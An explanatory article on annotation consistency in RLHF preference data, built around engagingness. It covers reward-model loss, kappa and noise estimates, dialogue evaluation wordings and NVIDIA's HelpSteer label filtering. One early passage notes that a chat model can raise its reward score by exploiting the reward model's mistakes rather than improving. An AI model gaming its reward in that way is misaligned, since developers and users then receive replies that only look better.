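# Consistent Annotation and Stable Guidelines in Preference Data for Subjective Qualities such as Engagingness

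## Preference labels, reward models and measures of agreement

Preference data record human judgements about which of two replies from a language model is better. Companies train chat models on them because nobody has written a formula for a good reply, but most people can read two replies and pick one. Annotators make these judgements, usually for a data vendor (a firm that recruits and pays them). They follow annotation guidelines, which are written instructions on what to judge and how to settle hard cases.

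Engagingness is an annotator's judgement of how far a reply invites the user to continue. It differs from engagement, which is what users measurably do, such as returning or sending more messages. For some qualities, guidelines can refer to an external standard, such as whether a piece of code runs. Engagingness has no such standard, so two careful annotators can pick opposite replies without either making a mistake, and both choices go into the training data.

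### From one pair to a trained chat model

Suppose a user writes that she has just quit her job. One reply congratulates her and wishes her luck. Another congratulates her and asks what she will do with her first free Monday. Following guidelines to choose the reply more likely to make the user write back, an annotator picks the one that asks a question. The conversation, the two replies and his choice make up one preference pair. Many interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training.

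The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps: annotators rank replies; developers then merge the rankings where several people judged the same replies, train a reward model on the result, and use its scores to adjust the chat model.

A reward model takes in a conversation and a reply and puts out one number, the score. Training ties scores to labels through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers B is

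$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual choice:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

This is also the loss that Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give for the scoring model behind Meta's engagement-trained chat models.

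Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the plain congratulation 0.2 and the question 1.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the question winning is 0.731, and the loss on our annotator's label is −ln 0.731 = 0.31. If a second annotator prefers the plain congratulation, the loss on her label is −ln 0.269 = 1.31. Training on the first label moves the scores apart, and training on hers moves them together. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.269 for the first label and 0.731 for hers. If 73 annotators in 100 chose the question and 27 the congratulation, these effects would cancel when the scores were about one point apart, and the scores would settle there.

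So a reward model of this form does not need unanimous labels. With enough labels and a stable share favoring each response, it represents disagreement as a smaller gap between scores. If each pair has only one label, the model has to average across similar pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic checked the predicted probabilities. For reward models trained only on helpfulness labels, the share of correct predictions at each score difference followed the formula closely. The formula also implies considerable inconsistency. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from it, and 33.6% of them differed from the label that a noiseless comparison would give.

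Once the reward model is trained, developers have the chat model reply to many prompts and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. Label quality matters especially at this step, because the chat model can raise its score through the reward model's mistakes as easily as through real improvement. Bai and colleagues split their pairs in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained chat models against one of the two. Both reward models gave the new replies similar scores at first, but later in training the reward model that wasn't being used gave lower scores than the other.

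The updated chat model then writes the replies for the next set of pairs. A round is one cycle of collecting labels, training the reward model and updating the chat model, and a batch is the set of pairs added to the training data at one time. Anthropic ran roughly one round a week for about five weeks, mixing new pairs with old. Labels from earlier rounds therefore continue to affect the reward model.

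### Agreement, kappa and the noise rate

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which two people choose the same reply. Between different annotators it measures inter-annotator agreement. Set against the same annotator's own earlier labels, it measures self-consistency. Two people who flip coins agree half the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

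Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each person picks each option. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement.

Anthropic's project supplies a useful figure. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" means, and they vetted workers by the quality of their writing, without filtering on agreement. When they checked afterwards, on about 320 pairs, they found average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, which they called poor. (Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the 63% as agreement among the annotators themselves, which is a misreading.)

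If the labels are balanced, so that each option wins half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26. If both groups had instead picked the left-hand reply 70% of the time, chance alone would produce 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% agreement, and the same 63% would give a kappa of 0.12. For comparison, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) estimated 73% agreement between labellers and researchers, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported 72.6% among the labellers who produced its training data. With balanced labels, both figures give a kappa of about 0.45.

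Label noise means labels that differ from the one a stated standard would give, and the noise rate, $e$, is their share. Getting from agreement to $e$ takes an assumption about who is wrong. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that two people each miss it at the rate $e$, independently. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since with two options two wrong answers coincide:

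$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e + 2e^2$$

Setting this to 0.63 gives $2e^2 - 2e + 0.37 = 0$, and the root below one half is

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2 \times 0.63 - 1}}{2} = \frac{1 - 0.510}{2} = 0.245$$

or about 24.5%. In Anthropic's case this means assuming that the researchers slip as often as the crowdworkers. If the researchers' choices are the standard, the crowdworkers' noise rate is simply 37%, and if the researchers miss one pair in ten it comes out near 34%. The sample is also small. With 320 pairs the 63% is uncertain by about five points either way, which stretches the equal-error estimate from roughly 20% to 30%.

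Bai and colleagues' results count against the 37% reading. On those 320 pairs, their reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. That should happen only by chance if the crowdworkers' labels were the researchers' labels with some flipped at random. It could happen if everyone makes random errors and the reward model has averaged them out, or if the crowdworkers share tastes that the researchers lack, but an agreement rate isn't enough to determine which.

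*TripScore* (2025) tested a version of the assumption that raters' errors are independent, using three raters who judged travel plans with three possible answers. Under that assumption, a pairwise agreement of 71.69% implies that each rater matched the underlying answer 83.9% of the time and that all three should agree on 59.4% of items. The observed figure was 59.0%. This check can't test the assumption for preference pairs without ties, because with only two options the pairwise rate among three raters determines the three-way rate, whatever the cause of disagreement.

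A constant noise rate is a simplification. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who mislabel pairs more often when the two responses are close in quality, which seems more realistic. Annotators can also disagree without either making an error. For example, if every pair had a Bradley-Terry score difference of about 1.13, two annotators would agree 63% of the time.

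### What noisy test labels do to measured accuracy

Developers usually grade a reward model by the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the annotator's choice the higher score. People tend to take test labels as correct, a habit that *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) calls a fallacy. (Noise in the training labels is a separate matter: reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) still scored well above chance after training on half-random labels.)

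Suppose a reward model picks the truly better reply at some rate, its true accuracy, and the test labels are wrong at the rate $e$, independently of the model's mistakes. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

$$\text{measured} = \text{true} \times (1-e) + (1-\text{true}) \times e = e + (1-2e) \times \text{true}$$

At $e$ = 0.25 the formula becomes 0.25 + 0.5 × true. A true accuracy of 70% is measured as 60%, 80% as 65%, and a perfect reward model's 100% as 75%. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves this ceiling for a wider class of noise. It also shows that a noisy test set remains a sound basis for choosing between models, because whatever maximises accuracy on the noisy labels also maximises it on clean ones.

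When label noise shrinks a ten-point gain in measured accuracy to five points, detecting it takes about four times as many pairs, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. For example, if two reward models score the same pairs and choose different replies on 30% of them, a conventional test (5% significance, 80% power) needs roughly 230 pairs with clean labels and 930 with noisy ones. If each model has its own test pairs, the ratio is closer to five, because noise also moves measured accuracies towards 50%, where they vary more.

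Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, state the independence assumption explicitly and derive bounds for cases where it fails. It probably fails for reward models, because the same annotators often supply both training and test labels. If they all favour longer replies, the reward model learns to favour them too, and the test labels count this as correct, so measured accuracy is higher than the formula allows.

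Raters agree only moderately on matters of taste, which sets a low benchmark for models. *TASTE* (2026) had five people judge each pair of AI-generated graphic designs, and a single rater matched the panel's majority about 74% of the time. The paper advises being suspicious of any model that scores above 78%.

### Four causes of inconsistent labels

The simplest cause is careless error, as when an annotator misreads a reply, hurries, or loses track of the question. Anthropic saw a version of this when crowdworkers had to provoke harmful replies while also choosing the least harmful one, a confusing combination that often led to wrong labels. Such errors should lower annotators' self-consistency, and should become less common when annotators slow down or discuss their choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80%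 of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Much of their disagreement may have been due to oversight, although discussion also makes people conform.

Differences of taste persist when annotators judge the same text again. For example, one annotator may consistently find the question about the free Monday warm, while another finds it pushy. Whether this disagreement counts as noise depends on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that if their job is to extend the designers' judgement to new cases, disagreement is error, but if they stand in for a population, one should not expect much agreement and kappa is the wrong check. Differences of taste also make careless annotators harder to detect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses the common practice of comparing annotators with an expert, which is difficult because diligent annotators also differ from the expert.

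Guideline change is a deliberate edit to the instructions. Suppose the company adds a rule against rewarding a reply merely for ending on a question, and the share of annotators who choose the free-Monday reply falls from 73% to 27%. Annotators within each batch agree as often as before, so measuring agreement within a batch doesn't reveal the change. But if the company pools equal-sized batches from before and after the edit, the shares average to 50%, and the reward model learns to score the two replies equally, even though the old and new guidelines each clearly favored one. Real edits rarely have such a drastic effect, but the wording of the question does affect labels. When *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked for one overall preference, annotators agreed 61.65% of the time; with separate questions about helpfulness and safety, they agreed 69.00% and 66.53% of the time.

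Annotation drift is a change in how annotators apply instructions whose wording has stayed the same. Bai and colleagues suspected something similar when the gaps between their models' ratings were narrower than in an earlier experiment. They had also changed how the models sampled replies, but they thought crowdworkers might have come to expect more after using better models, or the pool of workers might have changed. Having annotators relabel old pairs mixed into new batches would expose drift. A fall in agreement alone would not, because pairs also get harder to judge as models improve. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of labels on replies from the company's earliest models and 67% on replies from its latest.

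Engagingness labels can be affected by inattention, differences in taste, changes to the guidelines and shifts in an annotator's judgment, all at once. There is no answer key, and tastes in conversation vary a great deal, so a careless label looks the same in the data as one that reflects an unusual taste. Because the guidelines alone define engagingness, editing them changes what the reward model is supposed to measure. Even if the wording stays fixed, whether a reply invites an answer depends partly on how fresh it seems. An annotator who has read several hundred replies that end on a friendly question may no longer feel invited by the next one.

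## Engagingness as a question put to annotators: dialogue research since 2019

If the guidelines define engagingness, then what "engaging" means in a dataset depends on the question its annotators answered, and dialogue researchers have tried several. An early example, *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019), used conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams that build social chatbots. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged more than 15,000 of these conversations, or about 160,000 turns. Asking about engagement directly took too long, so the workers answered yes-or-no questions instead. Two of these stood in for engagement. One asked whether the reply was interesting, meaning that it gave novel and relevant information, and the other asked whether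 the worker agreed with "I want to continue the conversation".

When the user says she has just quit her job, the reply about her first free Monday should get a yes for "continue" because it is easy to answer, but a no for "interesting" because it contains no information. Annotators said yes to "interesting" for 16% of replies and to "continue" for 71%, so the two answers differed on at least 55% of replies. They could match on 45% at most, against 36% expected by chance, so kappa between them can't exceed 0.14. A company would therefore get very different training labels depending on which question it used, even though one may be a stricter test of the same quality.

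The heading of the "continue" question is about what the annotator wants, but the explanation underneath requires only that there be a natural way to go on. An annotator who is bored but can think of an answer has to decide whether to follow the heading or the explanation.

Yi and colleagues do not report annotator agreement for the yes-or-no questions. Their kappa of 0.42 comes from a later test, in which four annotators rated 250 interactions from 1 to 5 for coherence and engagement. Percentage agreement would be of little use for the "interesting" question, because two annotators who each said yes to a random 16% of replies would agree 73% of the time.

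### Choosing the wording by agreement

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, treated the wording itself as something to optimise. In their method, annotators read two whole conversations side by side and choose between the speakers. This exposes faults that a single reply can't show, such as repetition. (One friendly question at the end of a reply may be inviting, but six in a row probably aren't.) They tested 13 wordings, three of them for engagingness:

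- "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" (82.5% agreement)
- "Which speaker do you think is more captivating?" (84.2%)
- "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" (87.5%)

These figures are much higher than the 63% from Anthropic's project, but high values are easier to reach on this measure, which is the share of annotators who chose the more popular option. If 87.5% choose one speaker, two annotators picked at random agree 78% of the time. Li and colleagues also handpicked the single pair of conversations used for the engagingness wordings so that the comparison would have a clear answer. One conversation was between two humans and the other between a human and a weak, repetitive model. In their main experiments, annotators saw each pair at most once, so there are no repeated labels from which to calculate agreement on ordinary pairs.

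Each wording received about 20 answers, so each percentage is uncertain by roughly 15 points either way. The five-point gap between the best and worst engagingness questions could easily be due to chance. So could the larger gap among the interestingness questions, between 86.7% for the best wording and 69.6% for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?"

The winning question nevertheless became popular. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper on Facebook's BlenderBot, reused it word for word to measure engagingness, because Li and colleagues had optimised it for agreement. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) used the same question in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* but called the result "preference". That label seems more accurate, since people can prefer a speaker for being knowledgeable or polite, or because the other one is repetitive.

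In this example, the wording with the highest agreement was arguably also the broadest of the three, which is some evidence against the idea that higher agreement requires a narrower question. Li and colleagues thought agreement made it more likely that workers understood the question in the same way, but did not guarantee that they understood it as intended.

### Checklists, scales and labels for behaviour

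*ENDEX* (2022) gave annotators more help by adding a checklist to its question, "Does the Reply express engagement in a dialogue context?" A reply counts as engaged if it offers emotional or informative interaction, uses interesting language such as a joke, or seeks conversation, for example with a good question. It counts as non-engaged if it is generic or makes no sense, if it is plain and doesn't seek to continue the conversation, or if the speaker is talking to himself. One item from either list is enough. "You are most welcome" is the model example of a non-engaged reply.

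Three Mechanical Turk workers in the United States judged each Reddit exchange. The main text reports 150 exchanges, while the appendix reports 300. Agreement was 0.34 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. If the labels were balanced, this would mean that two annotators agreed 67% of the time.

*ENDEX* also lists an agreement of 0.51 for PredEng-600, a set of 600 exchanges, but other researchers built that dataset earlier, so the figure does not measure agreement under this checklist. The paper lists no agreement for the remaining test sets, BETTER (297 items), FED-ENG (261) and GRADE (150, judged for coherence).

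The checklist leaves a lot to the annotator's judgment, which may be why agreement was low. Annotators still have to decide whether a question is good or a phrase interesting. A reply can also satisfy both lists, as when a speaker amuses himself with a joke that has nothing to do with the other person, and the instructions don't specify which list takes precedence.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal Memory Matters*, report much higher agreement. They tested Chinese-language chatbots that bring up topics from earlier conversations, and defined engagingness as how far the chatbot recognizes the user's "personal attributes, preferences, and interests" and addresses them in its replies, so that the user keeps taking part. The annotators were six students, all native speakers, who had passed a qualification test of ten dialogues. They scored replies 0, 1 or 2. Two annotators judged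 each of the 200 entries, and a third settled disagreements.

The kappa of 0.70 is an average over several criteria, and for engagingness alone it was 0.63. Wu and colleagues also checked the labels daily and had annotators redo any batch with agreement below 0.6, so the final figure was unlikely to fall far below that. Many of the replies must also have been easy to score, since three of the systems almost never mentioned the past and averaged between 0.02 and 0.07 out of 2.

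*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch and colleagues, 2022) replaces the overall rating with ABC-Eval, a method in which annotators go through a conversation reply by reply and mark whether specific behaviours are present. Its 16 yes-or-no labels, divided among eight tasks, include whether the chatbot contradicts something the user said and whether it needlessly repeats itself. Finch and colleagues expected such labels to be more reliable and informative than ratings or comparisons, and they refined the categories to raise annotator agreement.

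*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) describes the resulting dataset as 400 conversations between university students and four chatbots. The annotators came from SurgeHQ, a crowdwork platform, and had to train on three prepared conversations before joining. The dataset has two rounds of labels for 1,634 replies. Judging whether a reply contradicts an earlier one is much easier than judging whether it is engaging, but a reply can be free of contradiction and repetition and still be dull.

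### Pairwise choices against absolute scores

These studies are hard to compare because their wording, annotators and items all differ. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared two formats on the same task. Annotators judged how well a reply to a worry about vaccines connected with an opinion the reader already held, such as strong support for the military. In the first round, Stureborg and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers either to score single replies from 1 to 5 or to choose the better of two, with "equal" as a third option. Agreement was 44.2% for scores and 57.3% for choices.

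Ties account for part of the gap. Annotators often give two replies the same score even when they would prefer one if asked to choose, and 19.5% of pairs were tied under scoring, compared with 8.5% under direct choice. Ties also affect how much agreement to expect by chance. If annotators otherwise favour each side equally often, chance agreement is 36% for scores and 43% for choices, which gives kappas of about 0.13 and 0.26.

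This calculation assumes that the 44.2% measures how often two people's scores put the same reply ahead, which fits the paper's remark that pairwise choices improved agreement on the eventual ranking. If it instead measures how often two people gave exactly the same score, chance agreement could be as low as 20% and kappa as high as 0.30, and the advantage of pairwise choice would disappear.

In the second round agreement on pairwise choices rose to 73.2%. The format was the same, but nearly everything else had changed:

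- Only the top 8% of workers, by their scores on the tutorial, got an invitation.
- Pay went from about $15–20 an hour to $25–30, with $100 bonuses for the best quarter.
- Stureborg and colleagues regularly checked the labels and sent workers feedback.
- Larger and stronger models wrote the replies.

The increase therefore can't be credited to training alone, and workers in both rounds had taken the same nine-example tutorial. Selection probably mattered a good deal. The tutorial had correct answers, so picking the top scorers meant picking people who agreed with the researchers and would tend to agree with each other. Selecting annotators this way is sensible when a task has clear criteria, as this one did, but for engagingness it could also exclude careful people with different tastes.

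Smith and colleagues compared five formats for evaluating conversations and found that none was best overall. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when one model's replies were plainly less appropriate than the other's. Comparing whole conversations was better for differences that only emerge over several turns. Rating one model at a time worked well when the models differed only in size. However, Smith and colleagues warn that annotators' use of a scale can shift over time, so researchers have to collect new ratings for old models whenever they test a new one. This annotation drift makes absolute scores hard to compare when labels are collected in rounds.

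Higher agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee better training data either. Stureborg and colleagues trained small language models to predict which reply people would prefer. A BERT-based model was right on 80.8% of test pairs after training on scores and 77.0% after training on preferences, while a Llama-2-based one did better with preferences (73.9% against 68.7%). Most of the training labels came from GPT-4-Turbo, so this isn't a clean test of human labels. But preferences do leave out how much better one reply was, which scores record.

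### Whether higher agreement means a better measure

A rule that marks a reply as engaging whenever it contains a question can be applied with perfect consistency by a computer, but it isn't a good measure of engagingness. *ENDEX* tested a rule for detecting questions against human judgements of engagingness. The correlation was 0.32 on FED-ENG, the highest correlation on that dataset, but 0.19 on the paper's own Reddit set and 0.07 on PredEng-600.

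The same problem appears in Wu and colleagues' human evaluation. On one of their test sets, GPT-4 averaged 0.50 for engagingness, ahead of 0.34 for their own system. It scored higher by repeatedly bringing up old topics, which Wu and colleagues found unnatural, and the annotators gave it lower marks for overall quality (1.04, against 1.23 or more). Their definition made engagingness easier to agree on by tying it to the user's history and interests, but it left out whether the user would enjoy being reminded of them over ten turns. A chat model trained on those labels would learn to bring up old topics repeatedly, as GPT-4 did.

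The type of conversation determines what a definition of engagement can safely leave out. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* that length is a reasonable sign of engagement in casual chat, while in emotional support it matters more whether people express their feelings. For conversations about giving to charity, they measured engagement by the amount a simulated user decided to donate. Software can record that amount without any disagreement, but a user who enjoys the conversation and gives nothing scores zero.

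To keep their task well defined, Stureborg and colleagues measured how well a reply linked two ideas and left out how engaging or persuasive it was, which they considered much more subjective.

A standard result from psychometrics helps to put numbers on the trade. Let $r$ be a question's reliability, the correlation between two annotators' answers, and let $v$ be the correlation between its perfectly reliable version and the quality the researcher cares about. If annotators' errors are independent, then

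$$\text{correlation of one label with the quality} = v\sqrt{r}$$

Treating the kappas as reliabilities illustrates this roughly. Suppose a broad question has $r$ = 0.34, like the *ENDEX* checklist, and covers the whole concept, so $v$ = 1. One label then correlates with the quality at 0.58. A narrow question with $r$ = 0.63, like Wu and colleagues' definition, does better only if its $v$ is above 0.73. Averaging three annotators raises the reliabilities to 0.61 and 0.84, and the narrow question then needs a $v$ above 0.85. As more annotators are added, this threshold approaches 1, because averaging reduces random error but can't restore what the question left out.

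However, a broad question with low agreement may not measure much. At a reliability of 0.34, only about a third of the variation in the labels reflects anything the annotators share. Assuming that $v$ = 1 is also optimistic, because one annotator may take "engaging" to mean warm, another funny and a third easy to answer. The average then depends on who is in the pool, and hiring different people changes the concept being measured. Low agreement does not show which of these is happening. A narrow question at least measures something the researcher can name, and if the resulting chat model behaves badly, the researcher can more easily see what to change.

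This is a good argument against relying on a single broad question, but high agreement doesn't show that narrow questions cover the whole quality. It is better to ask both narrow questions and a broad one about the same replies, then check how well the narrow answers predict the broad ones when averaged over several annotators. Finch and colleagues did something similar when they identified the nine behaviours most informative about the quality of a conversation. The check depends on the reliability of the broad rating, so extra annotators are most useful for that question.

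## Labels bought from a vendor: NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets

The chipmaker NVIDIA used a similar plan to buy labels for helpfulness rather than engagingness. In its first two HelpSteer projects, annotators hired through a vendor answered both narrow questions and a broad one about each reply, and in the second project several people judged the same pair. NVIDIA also published its guidelines, which makes the projects unusually easy to study. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert calls collecting such data one of the most opaque parts of the process and names the HelpSteer releases as the largest recent ones.

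### The contract

A company first needs a vendor with workers available. According to Lambert, vendors have more demand than they can staff, so they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win new business. Some vendors have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. After settling the contract, the company and vendor agree on instructions, which are long documents covering many corner cases and priorities.

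Labels then arrive weekly. In Lambert's example, a contract worth about $500,000 runs for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, while the buyer works out what it wants and how annotators should judge it. He expects buyers to throw out a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

The buyer can't easily pause labeling to rethink its guidelines, because vendors plan their staffing weeks or months ahead. Labels also lose value over time, since the replies should come from the buyer's current family of models. Suppose a company discovers after the fourth of six equal batches that its annotators have been rewarding any reply that ends with a question. It can rewrite the guidelines and keep the old labels, which leaves two-thirds of its final data following the abandoned rule, or it can discard them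 and lose two-thirds of what it paid for. If it had found the problem after the first batch, discarding the labels would have lost only a sixth.

Lambert describes first-time buyers who reach the final weeks still collecting labels on replies from models they don't trust. He thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on preference data they never use in a final model.

### Single replies, scored one at a time

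NVIDIA's first project, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), had a simpler design. A single in-house model wrote four replies to each of 10,459 prompts. Annotators working through Scale AI, a large data vendor, scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

About 200 people in the United States annotated the replies. They passed preliminary assignments, including an English test, and then took a training course that ended with 35 sample replies to score. At least two people at the vendor reviewed every annotation, and NVIDIA then did its own checks. The finished dataset has 37,120 scored replies, about 11% fewer than the model wrote.

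The guidelines describe every point on every scale. A reply scores 4 for helpfulness if it is "completely aligned with the spirit" of the request, and 3 if it is mostly aligned but has some room for improvement. These descriptions narrow the choice, but annotators still have to decide how much room for improvement should lower the score.

The four narrow scores together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. A company could run the same kind of check for engagingness, but the figure is probably too high. The same annotator gave each reply all five of its scores, so someone who liked a reply may have raised all of them.

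Each reply in the dataset had only one annotator, so agreement between annotators can't be calculated. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 that Wang and colleagues report comes from a separate test in which volunteers ranked replies from three finished models by helpfulness.

### Preferences with an order of priorities

For the next release, NVIDIA added direct comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored both replies as before and then chose a number from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, because NVIDIA wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of staying neutral. Annotators could also answer that neither reply was valid. Scale AI gave each pair to three to five annotators, who worked independently and wrote down their reasons.

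The guidelines rank four criteria: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. When criteria conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence. Annotators should choose "slightly better" when the difference is minor or "a matter of personal preference". If two replies are otherwise tied, they should prefer the shorter one.

Under these rules, an annotator comparing the two replies to the woman who quit her job would probably pick the plain congratulation. Both replies are appropriate and free of errors, so length decides the choice, and the question about her first free Monday counts only as extra words. Annotators could apply this rule very consistently, and a reward model trained on their labels would learn to score the more engaging reply lower.

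The written reasons suggest that annotators focused on qualities other than engagingness. When NVIDIA had a language model classify the reasons, it found that 2.7% mentioned how engaging a reply was and 5.9% mentioned any stylistic quality, such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their advice to focus on substance worked. The agreement figures for this dataset are therefore weak evidence about agreement on engagingness.

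Even with detailed guidelines, some boundaries between preference strengths are blurred. In the published example of "better", the middle strength, the annotator's justification is that "one could consider" the reply better because it has some additional information, which sounds more like a slight preference. Some annotators also wrote that two replies were equally good, although the scale didn't allow ties.

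### What changed in the third release

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept the scale and built on the 2024 guidelines, but extended them to new kinds of task.

| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI; Translated for languages other than English |
| Task | Score single replies from 0 to 4 | Score both replies, then compare them | Compare two replies |
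| Annotators per item | 1 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Main additions to the guidelines | A description of every score | Ranked criteria; shorter reply wins ties | Comments and coding style; replies in the expected language |
| Size after filtering | 37,120 replies | 9,125 pairs, of which 7,118 went into training and validation | 40,476 pairs |

Annotators now needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, or fluency for tasks in other languages. They could search the internet but not use language models. NVIDIA also shortened the written reasons to one or two sentences, from an average of four in 2024.

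The new rule about code seems to have affected the reward models. A model trained only on the code pairs scored 65.5% on the code questions of RM-Bench and 54.8% on those of JudgeBench, two tests of reward models. A model trained only on the science pairs scored higher on both, at 68.5% and 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guidelines caused this, because the tests measure only whether code is correct, while their annotators also judged comments and style. If they are right, the annotators followed NVIDIA's guidelines, and the reward model learned a quality that the tests don't measure.

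The two vendors' labels also differed in strength. Scale AI's annotators most often chose 2 or −2, while preferences from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements. Another possible reason is that the multilingual prompts were older and perhaps easier, which would leave less difference between replies.

These habits matter because NVIDIA trains on the strength of a preference as well as its direction. If $m$ is the strength, from 1 to 3, the loss for one pair becomes

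$$L = -m \ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

In the 2024 experiments, a reward model trained this way scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 when every label counted equally. Wang and colleagues argue that the weighting also reduces the effect of mistakes, which should be more common among slight preferences. But a label of 2 counts twice as much as a label of 1, so a vendor whose annotators habitually say "better" where others say "slightly better" has more influence on what the model learns.

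Pooling the 2025 data didn't help either. The reward model trained on the English pairs scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and the one trained on the multilingual pairs scored 82.4%, but a model trained on both scored only 78.5%. Reply length affected the English model much more than the multilingual one. The English model chose the right reply 84.6% of the time when the wrong reply was short, but only 59.8% when it was long. For the multilingual model, the figures were 84.7% and 78.3%. The pairs differ in language, prompts and annotators as well as vendor, so it isn't clear which of these caused the pooled model's lower score.

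### Keeping the three labels that agree

When a pair had more than three labels, NVIDIA kept the three closest to one another. It then removed pairs whose three labels were more than two points apart, about 10% of the 2024 data, and rounded the average of the three to a whole number. The result was zero in 22% of the remaining pairs, which NVIDIA also left out of training. About 70% of pairs remained after both exclusions.

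Suppose five annotators give a pair the labels −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2. The closest three are 1, 1 and 2, so the pair enters the dataset as a slight preference for the second reply, with nearly perfect agreement. This label leaves out the two annotators who clearly preferred the first reply. The average of all five labels is −0.2, which rounds to zero.

Adding annotators makes this kind of agreement easier to find. Of any five labels, at least three must be on the same side of zero, and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart. A pair with five labels therefore always passes the first test, even if all five people chose at random. Wang and colleagues say they would exclude a pair labeled −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, but it would have passed this test with a fifth label anywhere on the scale.

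After the second step, the labels that NVIDIA kept for each training pair all favour the same reply and can differ only in how strongly they favour it. The only opposing labels that can pass the first test are −1 and 1. Any mixture of three of them averages to a third of a point either way, which rounds to zero, so the pair is not used for training.

NVIDIA measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones:

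$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between two annotators' labels}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

To see how much the filters contribute, imagine three annotators who pick one of the six numbers at random. Their weighted kappa is 0. A quarter of their pairs nevertheless pass both steps. Within those pairs the average squared difference is 4/3, while chance would produce 28/3, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. (It is 0.77 if −1 and 1 count as one step apart instead of two.) The reported figures are:

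| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, unfiltered | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, closest three labels, wide spreads removed | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, pairs averaging zero also removed | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered, pairs averaging zero included | 0.890 |

The agreement of 0.489 before filtering and the large share of pairs kept after filtering show that NVIDIA's annotators were not choosing at random. The 0.878 adds very little evidence, since random labels could score almost as well after the same filtering. A company buying labels should therefore ask its vendor for the agreement before filtering and the share of pairs removed.

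The apparent improvement between releases also needs care. The 2025 paper compares its 0.890 with 0.878 for the older dataset, but lists that dataset at 9,125 pairs, which seems to include pairs averaging zero. The 2024 paper gives 0.843 for the version with those pairs. Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement in 2025 to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but the figure was calculated after filtering, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

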